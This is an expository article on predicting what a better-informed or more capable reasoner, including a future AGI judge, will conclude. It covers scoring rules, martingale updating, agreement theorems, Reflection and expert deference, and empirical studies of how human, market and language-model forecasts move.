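# Predicting what a more capable reasoner would conclude

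## What is the problem of predicting a more capable reasoner?

Predicting a more capable reasoner means forecasting how another person, group or machine (the *target reasoner*) will answer a question, when the forecaster believes the target knows more, thinks further or judges better. Patients do this while waiting for a specialist's opinion, and lawyers do it when advising a client on how a higher court will rule. In most everyday cases, events eventually show who was right. The problem is harder when no clear outcome will ever settle the question and a forecast can be checked only against the target's answer.

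In 2021, Ozzie Gooen, who works on forecasting methods, suggested that some forecasting questions could be left unresolved until after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of thinking. He thought judges with AGI's help could settle hard questions more cheaply and perhaps far more accurately than anyone can today. A commenter replied that forecasters would then be guessing at an AGI's probabilities, which seemed to raise the problem of "predicting what someone smarter than me would do". Gooen agreed that this was an issue, said he was unsure how large a one, and asked whether the commenter knew of much literature on it. His proposal was part of a series of posts, *Prediction-Driven Collaborative Reasoning Systems*, which also has an instalment on letting people forecast someone's future choices.

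Machines already do some of this judging. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system in which AI agents with web access wrote 1,499 forecasting questions and, several months later, resolved them, meaning they determined the answers so that forecasts could be scored. It is less clear that current AI systems out-think the best human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. However, the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolates from them. An August 2026 survey, *AI forecasting in 2026*, found that a team of professionals had beaten the team of bots in every comparison up to then. But an agent that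 resolves a question months later doesn't need to forecast better than anyone, because it can look up what happened.

### The puzzle

The commenter's objection can be sharpened into an apparent paradox. If a forecaster can work out what the target reasoner will conclude, and regards that conclusion as better than her own, she ought to adopt it now, and her forecast then just reports her own opinion. If she can't work it out, she seems to have nothing to base a forecast on. Either way, prediction seems to have no separate role.

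The second half of this argument is too hasty, because someone who can't work out an answer may still have some idea what it will be. A patient who can't read the scan may still have reasonable grounds for thinking it 70% likely that the surgeon will advise an operation. (A more drastic worry, called Vinge's law after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is that a weaker mind cannot foresee a stronger one's choices at all.) The first half is more persuasive. If the forecaster regards the target as better placed to answer, her forecast and her own opinion can't be independent of each other. How they should be related depends on what makes the target more capable and which part of the target's answer she is trying to predict.

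### What "more capable" can mean

The simplest advantage is more evidence. An art historian who has seen a laboratory's analysis of a painting's pigments knows something that a gallery visitor does not. If she also knows everything relevant that the visitor knows, the two have *nested information*. In real cases, each person often has evidence the other lacks, as when a surgeon has seen the scan and the patient knows where it hurts.

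A target can also have thought for longer about the same evidence. Someone who glances at the number 8,051 will see that 2, 3 and 5 do not divide it, and might reasonably put the chance that it is prime at about 0.4. Someone with a few minutes and a pencil will find that it equals 83 × 97. Both have the same evidence about the world, but the first person still has *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows.

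Better judgement is the hardest of these to define. Two people may have the same evidence and unlimited time and still disagree about how strongly the evidence supports a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The basic rules of probability do not determine whether that person should become more confident that the next raven will be black. The answer depends on the *prior*, the probabilities the person started with, and some priors that break no rule make a person less confident after each black raven. Subjective Bayesians accept every internally consistent prior. Objective Bayesians add further requirements, such as spreading probability evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason not to. On the subjective view, a target whose prior differs from the forecaster's may simply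 be different, and calling its judgement better requires further argument.

An AGI judge of the kind Gooen had in mind would presumably have all of these advantages. Distinguishing them is still useful because a rule that works for a target who has only seen more evidence might fail for one who has thought more or had a different starting point.

### Verdicts, credences and reasons

The target's answer may be a verdict, such as guilty or not guilty, or a *credence*, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. Or the forecaster may want to predict the target's reasons for its answer. The commenter in 2021 had credences in mind, pointing out that an AGI that wasn't omniscient could offer only probabilities on hard questions.

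Michael Titelbaum's chapter *Beliefs and Degrees of Belief* lists credence alongside belief, disbelief and certainty as attitudes a person can take to a claim. A verdict carries less information than a credence. Two specialists who are 55% and 95% confident that a painting is genuine may both call it genuine, and a forecaster who predicted that verdict would be right about both. Verdicts also depend on a threshold. A newspaper might report that a man committed fraud while a criminal court with the same credence acquits him, because the court requires more confidence.

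The puzzle is strongest when we try to predict a reasoner's reasons as well as her conclusion. Someone who knows only roughly how common primes are can predict that a careful person will declare 8,051 composite, but to predict that she will say "because it is 83 × 97", they must already have factored the number.

### Predicting, deferring and picking out

Predicting what a reasoner would conclude is easy to confuse with trusting its conclusions. Philosophers have written a lot about *deference*, which means letting someone else's credences fix or guide one's own. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) likens it to giving someone power of attorney. In this literature, an "expert" can be a person who is smarter and better informed than oneself, but it can also be one's current evidence or the objective chances. One can defer on some questions and not others. In the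 paper's example, one defers to the weather forecaster about whether it will rain tomorrow, but not about whether to throw out last week's bananas.

Predicting someone's conclusions is different from deferring to them, and a person can do either without the other. A historian of a religious sect might predict its elders' rulings very accurately and believe none of them. A patient who signs a power of attorney before an operation defers to decisions that she may be unable to predict. *Local Trust*, an online essay, gives another example of deferring without predicting, in which a person must choose, before learning Alice's credences, whether to let her decide on a bet. Alice is somewhat overconfident when she is 75% sure, but the person still does at least as well on average by letting her decide.

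Both tasks assume that someone has already identified the more capable party. Eder and Brössel treat recognizing experts as a separate topic and leave deference to a companion article, Worsnip's *Deference to Experts*. Worsnip explains that recognizing experts is difficult partly because checking whether someone is usually right about a subject requires an independent way of knowing the truth about it, and a person who had that would need the expert less.

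Gooen's proposal involves all of this work but divides it among different people. Forecasters would predict the AGI's answers. Whoever runs the scheme would defer to the AGI by accepting the AGI's answers as final. Someone possibly less capable than any of the candidate systems would have to decide which one was good enough for the role.

### Credence, conditional probability and expectation

Credences can be understood roughly in terms of betting, though the link is loose, since some people hate to gamble. A person with credence 0.6 in a claim should be willing to pay up to $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the claim is true. Someone whose credences break the rules of probability can then end up buying tickets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, someone has credence 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. She will pay $75 for one ticket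 and $30 for the other, and since exactly one of them pays out, she loses $5 whatever happens.

*Conditional probability* is the probability of one thing on the supposition of another. Suppose a gallery visitor is wondering about a painting that a specialist will soon examine, and divides his credence among four possibilities:

| | Specialist says "genuine" | Specialist says "fake" |
|---|---|---|
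| Painting is genuine | 0.54 | 0.06 |
| Painting is fake | 0.08 | 0.32 |

His credence that the painting is genuine is 0.54 + 0.06 = 0.60. His credence that the specialist will *call* it genuine, which is his prediction of her, is 0.54 + 0.08 = 0.62. These credences are about different claims, so they need not be equal. To find his credence that the painting is genuine *given* that she says so, he divides the probability that it is genuine and she says so by the probability that she says so. The result is 0.54 / 0.62, or about 0.87, which measures how far he would follow her. If she does say "genuine", this becomes his new credence under the standard rule, *conditionalization*. He sets the possibilities in the right-hand column to zero and scales up the others, keeping their proportions, until they sum to 1.

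An *expectation* is the average of the possible values of a quantity, with each value weighted by its probability. The post *Assessing the evidence differently* gives an example. Somebody is 90% confident that the evidence gives a medical diagnosis a probability of 0.01, and 10% confident that it gives the diagnosis a probability of 0.9. Her expectation of that probability is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.099, which is not one of the values she thinks possible. Similarly, a forecaster's expected credence for the target reasoner may be a number that the forecaster is sure the target will never announce.

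### Calibration and scoring

Forecasters are *calibrated* when their stated probabilities match how often their claims turn out true. For example, about 70% of the claims they put at 0.7 are true. Calibration is worth having, but it is a weak test by itself. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "0.3" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

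A *scoring rule* turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), a review, says that Brier in 1950 was the first to look for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". A rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real credence. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, from the documentation of the software package scoringrules, gives formulas for the two best-known proper rules. Let *F* be the forecast probability of an event, and let *y* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better on both rules.

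The quadratic score, or Brier score, is (*F* − *y*)². A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not.

The logarithmic score of a forecast *F* is −log *F* if the event happens and −log(1 − *F*) if it does not. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.8 scores 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it does not.

We can see what it means for a scoring rule to be proper by working out the score that someone whose real credence is 0.8 should expect from each of several reports. The last column uses the absolute error |*F* − *y*|, which the teaching note *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) lists alongside the other two.

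| Reported probability | Expected quadratic score | Expected logarithmic score | Expected absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| 0.9 | 0.17 | 0.54 | 0.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | infinite | 0.20 |

Under the quadratic and logarithmic rules, she does best by reporting 0.8. Under absolute error, which seems just as natural, she does better by claiming a certainty she lacks.

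The two proper rules differ mainly in how they treat very small probabilities. The online text *Scoring Rules* notes that the logarithmic rule is more sensitive to them. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.01, another gives it 0.001, and the event happens. Their quadratic scores are almost the same (0.98 and just under 1.00), while their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 6.9. Which treatment is better depends on how much one cares about the difference between unlikely and very unlikely.

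Both formulas need a value for *y*. For a rain forecast, we get it by observing whether it rained. For the questions that Gooen wanted to leave until after AGI, *y* would have to be the target reasoner's answer, so a forecaster who wanted a good score would have reason to report what she expected the target to say.

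## What should I predict a better-informed reasoner will say?

Suppose the target reasoner differs from the forecaster only in that it will have all of her evidence and more. Both start from the same prior and update by conditionalization. The forecaster's expectation of the target's credence then equals her own present credence. If her credence is 0.30, the credences she thinks the target might end up with must average 0.30, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is.

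The proof takes one step. Call the claim *A*, and let *e*₁, *e*₂ and so on be the different things the target might learn, exactly one of which will turn up. By the ordinary rules of probability,

P(*A*) = P(*e*₁) × P(*A* | *e*₁) + P(*e*₂) × P(*A* | *e*₂) + …

where P stands for the forecaster's probabilities. Because the target starts from the same probabilities, P(*A* | *e*₁) is also the credence it will have if it learns *e*₁. The right-hand side is therefore the forecaster's expectation of the target's credence, and the left-hand side is her own credence.

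Economists call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. As Liang (2022) explains in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, the intuition is that anyone who expects more information to raise her credence should already have raised it. Liang also gives a converse, that for any spread of possible credences that averages to the forecaster's own, some source of evidence would produce exactly that spread. So the equality fixes only the average. To predict how far the target's credence is likely to move, the forecaster has to know something about the evidence the target will see.

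### A worked example

A family doctor has credence 0.30 that a patient has an infection. She refers him to a specialist, who will read her notes and run a test. The test comes back positive for 90% of people with the infection and 20% of people without it. Her probability of a positive result is 0.30 × 0.9 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.41.

| Test result | Probability | Specialist's credence | Probability × credence |
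|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.41 | 0.27 / 0.41 = 0.659 | 0.27 |
| Negative | 0.59 | 0.03 / 0.59 = 0.051 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to 0.30, as it should.

We can also work out how much of the doctor's uncertainty the specialist will remove. A standard measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is the variance *p*(1 − *p*), which is also the quadratic score that someone with credence *p* should expect. For the doctor it is 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. A rule called the law of total variance splits this into two parts:

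- The variance of the specialist's credence is 0.41 × (0.659 − 0.30)² + 0.59 × (0.051 − 0.30)² = 0.089. This is the part that the specialist resolves.
- The average variance that the specialist will still face is 0.41 × 0.659 × 0.341 + 0.59 × 0.051 × 0.949 = 0.121. This is the part that remains.

The first number is also the doctor's expected squared error if she predicts that the specialist will say 0.30. With a perfect test, the specialist would end up at 0 or 1, no uncertainty would remain, and the doctor's expected squared error would be the full 0.21. So, for a given starting credence, the more a target will learn, the less accurately anyone can predict its final credence, even though the expected final credence still equals the starting one.

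The doctor's best single prediction under squared error is therefore 0.30, even though the specialist will certainly not give that number. Under absolute error, her best prediction is 0.05, the more likely of the two values. If she were asked whether the specialist will think an infection more likely than not, she should answer 0.41, the probability of a positive test, because the specialist will think so exactly when the test is positive. All three answers are consistent with a credence of 0.30 in the infection. Where the format allows it, she loses least by giving the whole forecast, which is 0.66 with probability 0.41 and 0.05 with probability 0.59.

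This partly answers the puzzle from the previous section. When a forecaster trusts a better-informed target, the average of what she thinks it might say is her own opinion. The spread around that average is a separate prediction, which she can make well or badly.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The equality can fail when the forecaster has evidence that the target lacks. Suppose two geologists each start with a credence of 0.5 that there is oil under a field. The first has a seismic survey that is right 80% of the time and indicates oil, so her credence is now 0.80. The second has not seen her survey. He will run a different test that is right 90% of the time, and the two methods' errors are independent.

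His credence that there is oil will end up at either 0.9 or 0.1. Hers is 0.80, so she should give his test a probability of 0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74 of indicating oil. She should therefore expect his credence to average 0.74 × 0.9 + 0.26 × 0.1 = 0.692, which is lower than her own.

She expects him to end up further from what she thinks is the likely truth, even though he has the better test, because she has seen a piece of evidence for oil that he hasn't. If she sends him her survey, he will end up at about 0.97 if his test agrees with it and about 0.31 if it doesn't. The average, 0.74 × 0.97 + 0.26 × 0.31, is 0.80 again.

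In practice, it matters a lot whether the target will see the forecaster's evidence. A judge with access to the whole public record will have most of it, but perhaps not what the forecaster learned in conversation or from years in the trade. To the extent that this private evidence has moved her away from the view the public record alone would support, she should predict that the judge's conclusion will be closer to that view than her own.

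### Announcing a disagreement in advance

The first geologist can foresee that her colleague will probably be less confident of oil than she is. Suppose she tells him so. If her survey had pointed the other way, her credence would have been 0.20, she would have expected his to be about 0.31, and she would have told him that he would probably be more confident than she was. He can therefore infer the survey's result from what she says. Once he adds it to his own evidence, her expectation of his credence rises to 0.80, and she no longer expects him to be less confident than she is.

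Hanson (2002) proved in *Disagreement is unpredictable* that this holds in general. He assumed that the world has finitely many possible states, that two people share a prior that gives every state a nonzero probability, and that each person updates correctly on private information. Let *X* be the first person's estimate of some quantity, *Y* the second person's estimate, and *Z* the first person's expectation of *Y*. Then *Z* − *X* is the disagreement the first person expects. The geologist began with *X* = 0.80 and *Z* = 0.69.

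Two people have *common knowledge* of a fact when both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Hanson's first theorem is that if it is common knowledge that *Z* is at least as large as *X*, then *Z* equals *X*. The same holds if it is common knowledge that *Z* is no larger than *X*.

The proof uses the set of all possibilities that the pair's common knowledge leaves open. Over that set, the first person's estimates must average to the average of the quantity, for the same reason that the doctor's 0.30 was the average of 0.66 and 0.05. The second person's estimates must average to the same figure, and so must the first person's expectations of them. Hence *Z* − *X* averages to zero over the set. But if everyone knows that *Z* − *X* is never negative in the set, it must be zero everywhere in the set.

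According to a second theorem, the first person cannot reliably tell the second in which direction his later opinion will differ from her current one, even if he gets new private evidence in the meantime. If she is honest and has committed to announcing the direction, she will always have to report that she expects no difference. The second person can work that out beforehand, so he learns nothing from the announcement. Hanson remarks that her commitment to make it seems to be what removes the disagreement.

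Both theorems are about public disagreement. A geologist who keeps quiet is right to keep expecting her colleague to answer 0.69. The same is true of someone forecasting the answer of a judge who will never read her forecast. If the judge does read the forecasts, and can tell from them whether each forecaster expects its answer to be higher or lower than her own, there is much less room for foreseeable disagreement.

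An older and better-known result, which Robert Aumann proved in 1976, also depends on common knowledge. If two people share a prior, and their credences in a claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal. An example from Liang, put here in terms of playing cards, shows how demanding the common-knowledge condition is. Someone draws a card from a set numbered 1 to 4, and the claim is that it is a 1 or a 4. Ada learns only whether the card is in the lower pair or the upper pair. Ben learns only whether it is the 4. The card is the 2, so Ada's credence is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3.

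Ada and Ben can each work out the other's credence, but they still differ because Ben can't rule out the 3. If the card were the 3, Ada would not know whether Ben's credence was 1/3 or 1, so Ben doesn't know that Ada knows his credence. Ada knows that Ben's credence is lower than hers. If she told him that, he would realise that the card was in the lower pair, because with a card from the upper pair she would have expected his credence to be higher than hers. He would then move to 1/2 too.

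People can also reach agreement by repeatedly announcing their credences. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that this must happen after a finite number of rounds. But people may not agree on the credence that their combined evidence supports. In another of Liang's examples, two people immediately agree on 1/2, although their combined evidence would make them both certain that the claim is true. Hanson also points out that the process may never finish if new private information keeps arriving. His own theorem applies at any point in a conversation, so it is more relevant to a forecaster who can speak only once.

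### When the starting points differ

This all assumes a common prior. If the family doctor and the specialist had read the same notes and still started from different credences, her forecast would have to account for his starting point as well as her own.

Suppose he starts at 0.70 and she at 0.30, each knows the other's estimate, and they agree about how reliable the test is. He will move to 0.91 if the test is positive and 0.23 if it is negative. She thinks a positive result has probability 0.41, so she expects him to end up at 0.41 × 0.91 + 0.59 × 0.23, or about 0.51. He should expect to stay at 0.70 on average, and he should expect the test to bring her up from 0.30 to about 0.47. Each expects the test to move the other, on average, nearly halfway toward their own starting estimate. They can tell each other this without either having to change their estimate, which would be impossible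 under Hanson's theorem if they shared a prior.

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, proved that this pattern is general for yes-or-no questions, and for other questions under some conditions on the priors and the evidence. Each person expects information to move the other towards her own prior, never past it on average, and further when the information is better. In the simplest cases, the forecaster's expectation of the target's final estimate is

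(1 − α) × (target's prior estimate) + α × (forecaster's prior estimate)

where α runs from 0 for worthless evidence to 1 for evidence that settles the matter. The 0.69 in the oil example lies between 0.5 and 0.80 for the same reason. Kartik and his co-authors note that private information can put two people who share a prior in this position, since by the time one of them makes a prediction they no longer have the same beliefs.

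When α = 1, the difference in priors stops mattering. A forecaster who thinks the target will see decisive evidence should expect it, on average, to agree with her, however strange its prior. If she thinks it will see only a little evidence, she should predict something close to its current view. If the target holds views about her, it will expect the reverse, and as Liang observes, the two expectations cannot both be correct.

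### Foreseeing one's own change of mind

A person's future self is also a better-informed reasoner. Provided she forgets nothing and keeps reasoning properly, her future self will have all her present evidence and more, so her expected future credence should equal her present one. (Philosophers call a closely related requirement the Reflection principle.) She can still sometimes tell which way her opinion will probably move, because only the average of her possible future credences, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, has to match her present credence.

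Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, points to questions about whether something will happen by a certain date. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that a government will fall within ten months, spread evenly at 1% a month. If the government survives the first month, her credence should drop to 0.09 / 0.99, or about 9.1%. If it survives five months, her credence should be about 5.3%. She can be 99% sure at the start that her credence will be lower in a month. But she shouldn't lower it now, because there is a 1% chance that it will jump to 100%, and 0.99 × 9.1% + 0.01 × 100% comes to 10%. So a forecast that falls steadily for months doesn't by itself show that the forecaster was slow to update.

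In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, describes becoming more worried about an AI catastrophe each time he met a more capable system, although he had expected such systems to arrive. In his main example, someone is 80% confident that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart". She would put the probability of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, so her credence today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. She will probably raise it to 50% after seeing GPT-6, and there is nothing wrong with that.

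She makes the mistake Carlsmith has in mind when she doesn't imagine the future vividly enough. Asked in the abstract, she says her estimate would be 20% if GPT-6 were very impressive, which makes her overall estimate 18%. When the model arrives and is as impressive as she expected, her estimate rises to 50%. Nothing she saw surprised her, so her earlier answer must have been a poor prediction of her own reaction. Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. In a report, he put the risk by 2070 at 5% and the chance that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% once such systems exist, but when he thought about actually facing them, he expected to be considerably more frightened than 8% would warrant.

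As a useful check, he says that nobody should give more than a 1/*x* chance to her credence ever reaching *x* times what it is now. She should give no more than 50% to its doubling, for example, and no more than 10% to its growing tenfold. If the chance were any higher, those cases alone would pull the average of her possible future credences above her present one. The limit is severe for very small credences. Someone who puts the risk at one in five million has to be at least 99.99% sure that she'll never see evidence that raises her credence to 0.2%.

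According to Carlsmith, one should usually expect to move towards what one now thinks is true, but he gives an exception that he credits to Katja Grace. A person in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall would be big enough to kill her, so her credence that she will die is 8%. After one mile, she will learn from a sign whether there is a waterfall. She is therefore 80% confident that her credence will soon rise to 10%, although she thinks throughout that she will most likely survive. A sceptic about AI risk who thinks advanced AI is probably coming, and probably safe, may be in the same position.

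Two of Carlsmith's reservations limit how far this applies to real people. First, the later self has to be worth following. A person with a phobia of flying can predict that she'll think a crash much more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate now because of that. Second, people may make an estimate without considering how it would change. Carlsmith more than doubled his 5% estimate soon after publishing it, a change he should have thought less than 50% likely, and he suspects that he had simply been wrong. In such a case, he thinks it is better to admit the error than to keep the new estimate low for consistency. That seems right to me as a rule for correcting mistakes, but it also means that a failed check doesn't show which of the two estimates was wrong.

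He also reports that his level of concern rises and falls from day to day. A reader of the essay pointed out that the theory allows little of this. Someone at 20% can give at most a 2/3 chance to reaching 30%, and someone at 30% can give at most a 7/8 chance to dropping back to 20%. The probability of rising to 30% and dropping back ten times in a row is therefore under half a percent.

### Do real forecasts move predictably?

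Augenblick and Rabin (2019) base a test on that sort of limit in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*. The test uses only a record of someone's changing credences, so we don't have to know what those credences should have been. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes, and *uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the credence. For anyone who updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. For example, the specialist's credence jumps once, with an expected squared size of 0.089, and uncertainty falls by the same amount on average, from 0.21 to 0.121.

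The sums work the same way over several steps. Someone waiting to see whether two tosses of a fair coin both come up heads starts at 1/4, with uncertainty 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she goes to 1/2 and then to 0 or 1, for a total movement of 5/16. If it is tails, she drops to 0 and stays there, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, equal to her starting uncertainty. A person will show too much movement if she keeps changing her mind by large amounts without getting closer to certainty, and too little if she becomes certain with almost no reversals.

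Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to three large sets of data. A ratio of 1 is what correct updating would give on average.

| Source of probabilities | Events | Movement ÷ fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3,408 volunteer forecasters on world affairs, 2011–2014 | 291 | 1.20 |
| FanGraphs, an algorithm for baseball games, 2006–2010 | 11,753 | 0.93 |
| Betfair, a betting market, on sports, 2006–2014 | 286,257 | 1.05 |

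The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% too much. Under this test, excess movement means that forecasts tended to drift back towards 0.5, so anyone predicting a volunteer's next forecast should have moved their prediction slightly that way. Each person's excess was also fairly stable. Among people who made more forecasts than average, the correlation between the first and second halves of the year was 0.71. The organisers paid the volunteers for taking part and not for accuracy, which may have made them more careless. The betting market came much closer to the ideal, and its ratio fell to 1.01 when Augenblick and Rabin left out very small trades.

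The baseball algorithm was well calibrated and still failed. It looked up how often teams in similar situations had won, and ignored how the game had reached that point. Estimates made this way can be right on average and still change in ways that someone who remembered more could predict. So even when a target's answers are well calibrated, its revisions may be predictable.

*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. If a target shares this habit, it will probably reverse part of its initial response to weak evidence and move further in the direction of its initial response to strong evidence.

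The online post *Is Metaculus slow to update* examined about 1,000 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a site that publishes the median of its users' forecasts, and found that a rise one day made a rise the next day less likely. This fits the volunteers' excess movement better than the common suspicion that forecasting crowds update too slowly, which would make a second rise more likely. However, a median across users can reverse for reasons unrelated to how any one of them thinks, such as a change in who happened to forecast that day.

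Weather markets provide a direct test of whether one forecaster can predict another. *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) compared prices on Kalshi, a prediction market, with an official forecast that updates every hour. When the two disagreed, the official forecast's next revision tended to move towards the market. Traders hardly reacted when a revision came out. In Chicago, the market's moves shortly before and after publication added up to only 2% of the size of the revision. These results don't show that the official forecast misused its own data. A forecaster's revisions should be unpredictable only from information the forecaster already has, and the traders were better informed because they could read the official forecast and also look at other things.

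The language models that He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) examined in *Martingale Score* fail a simpler version of the test. The researchers had six models, the newest from the spring of 2025, reason about forecasting questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from an online debating forum, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Another model rated how strongly the reasoning supported the claim at each stage. The researchers then measured how the change in belief varied with the starting belief. If a model updates correctly, the slope of that relationship should be zero. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups, meaning that high starting beliefs tended to rise relative to low ones. Random error in the ratings would push the slope below zero, so it can't explain this result.

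On forecasting questions the effect was small. The average slope was 0.037, so the gap between two claims starting at 0.8 and 0.3 would grow by about 0.02 with each step of reasoning. On contested opinions the slope was nearly three times as large. When two copies of a model debated forecasting questions, no slope differed reliably from zero. The models reasoned further without looking up new evidence, so the results extend beyond predicting a reasoner that has only seen more evidence. Still, a good way to predict one of these models' final answers on a contested question would have been to find out its first reaction and guess that it would end up a little more convinced of it.

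## What does it mean to defer to an expert?

The family doctor could match her credence to her expectation of the specialist's because she knew he would start from the same notes and the same prior and add one more test. Forecasters often know much less. They may have no idea what evidence a better reasoner will read or how it will weigh that evidence, and still think that its credences are the right ones to have. Philosophers have tried to express this attitude in formulas that link a forecaster's credences to the expert's. Each formula also limits what the forecaster can consistently predict the expert will say.

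### Reflection and its relatives

Let π stand for the forecaster's own credences and P for the expert's, whatever they turn out to be. The simplest formula is *Reflection*:

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q*)

Here *q* is any claim, and ρ is any complete set of credences that the expert might have. If the forecaster supposes that the expert has exactly those credences, she adopts them under that supposition. The family doctor satisfies this condition because the specialist's credence will be 0.66 only if the test is positive, and supposing that it is positive, the doctor's own credence is also 0.66. Reflection also implies that the forecaster's current credence equals her expectation of the expert's, because these are the averages of the equation's left and right sides over everything the expert might think.

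The philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced the principle under this name in 1984, in "Belief and the Will", with one's own future self as the expert. The philosopher David Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance* (1980), had already proposed a relative of it in which the expert is objective chance, such as an atom's chance of decaying within a year. His *Principal Principle* is

C(*A* | *XE*) = *x*

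where C is any reasonable set of starting credences, *X* is the proposition that the chance of *A* at a certain time is *x*, and *E* is any other evidence that is "admissible" at that time.

Lewis explains admissibility with the example of someone who is sure that a coin is fair, even though it landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses. Her credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%, because the record is evidence about the outcome only through being evidence about the chance. If a fairly reliable witness then reports that the toss landed heads, her credence should be close to 100%, although the chance just before the toss was 50%. The report is inadmissible because it is direct evidence of the outcome. If she is unsure of the chance, her credence in heads should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by her credence in each. With credence 0.27 that the chance of heads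 is 50%, 0.22 that it is 35% and 0.51 that it is 80%, her credence in heads should be 62%.

The use of "expert" for a source of probabilities that one follows in this way goes back to *A Theory of Higher Order Probabilities* (Gaifman, 2016), first printed in 1986.

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, discusses two well-known counterexamples to Reflection. Joe vividly remembers having sushi for breakfast this morning. He expects to have forgotten it in a year, but that is no reason to doubt it now. Bob expects that by midnight he will be drunk and convinced that he can drive perfectly well, which is no reason for him to be convinced now. Joe's future self will have lost information, and Bob's will be reasoning badly. Van Fraassen (1995) replied that his critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would disturb his judgement.

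Elga's remedy for Joe is to follow what the adviser would think if she had one's extra information. He calls an adviser whom one treats in this way a *guru*:

π(*q* | P = ρ) = ρ(*q* | *X*)

where *X* is whatever the forecaster knows and the adviser doesn't. In his example, a weather forecaster puts the chance of rain at 5%, unaware that someone has been secretly seeding the clouds. The person seeding them shouldn't adopt the 5%. He should adopt the probability that she gives to rain on the supposition that someone is seeding the clouds. The geologist with the seismic survey is in the same position. If her colleague's test leaves him at 0.9, her own credence should be 0.97, which is where he would be if he had seen her survey.

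Deferring to your future self needs a further adjustment if you might lose track of time. In another of Elga's examples, a passenger without a watch is 50% confident that her train will ever come, and sure that if it does, it will come in exactly one hour. After 55 minutes she won't know whether the hour is up, so her confidence will have slipped to perhaps 40%. She can foresee this, but she shouldn't drop to 40% at the start. Her confidence now should match the confidence she will have in 55 minutes on the supposition that exactly 55 minutes have passed.

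Spohn (2023) takes another approach to forgetting in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*. He keeps the original principle for favourable changes, such as learning, and adds a backward-looking principle for unfavourable ones. He argues that the combined principle isn't just a special case of deferring to an expert.

Neither remedy makes Bob's midnight self worth following, because he will be drunk then and extra information won't make him sober. Bob has to judge how far to trust his reasoning in that state.

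### More information or better judgement

*Two mistakes about credence and chance* (Hall 2004) distinguishes two reasons for treating someone as an expert. A "database expert" has more information, while an "analyst expert" is better at judging what a given body of evidence supports. If a database expert knows everything the forecaster knows, it makes sense for her to adopt his actual credences. An analyst expert may know less than she does, so it makes sense to adopt the credences he would form in response to her evidence, as in the guru formula.

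The specialist in the medical example is purely a database expert, since he differs from the doctor only in having one more result. The AGI judge that Gooen imagined would presumably be both kinds of expert, but it might still lack information that a forecaster had learned privately, so the guru formula is safer for such a target. When the forecaster has no private information, *X* adds nothing and the formula reduces to Reflection.

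When she has evidence the target lacks, she should believe what the target would conclude if it had her evidence, but predict what it will conclude without that evidence. For the first geologist, these two numbers are 0.80 and, on average, 0.69.

Deferring to someone's judgement also changes what to expect when two people start from different credences. The doctor at 0.30 and the specialist at 0.70 had read the same notes, and each expected the test to move the other nearly halfway towards their own credence, so neither was deferring to the other. If the doctor had thought the specialist was the better judge of those notes, learning that he was at 0.70 would have moved her to 0.70 at once, and she would have expected no further movement on average. Similarly, a forecaster who expects a target to move towards her own starting credence isn't treating the target as an analyst expert, though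 she may well be right about the movement.

### Experts who doubt themselves

A target can be an expert of both kinds without being sure of it. Dorst and colleagues call an expert *modest* if it is not certain that its credences are the expert's. This is possible because "the expert" is a description, such as "the best-informed person in the room" or "whoever is responding correctly to this evidence", and someone can fit a description without knowing it.

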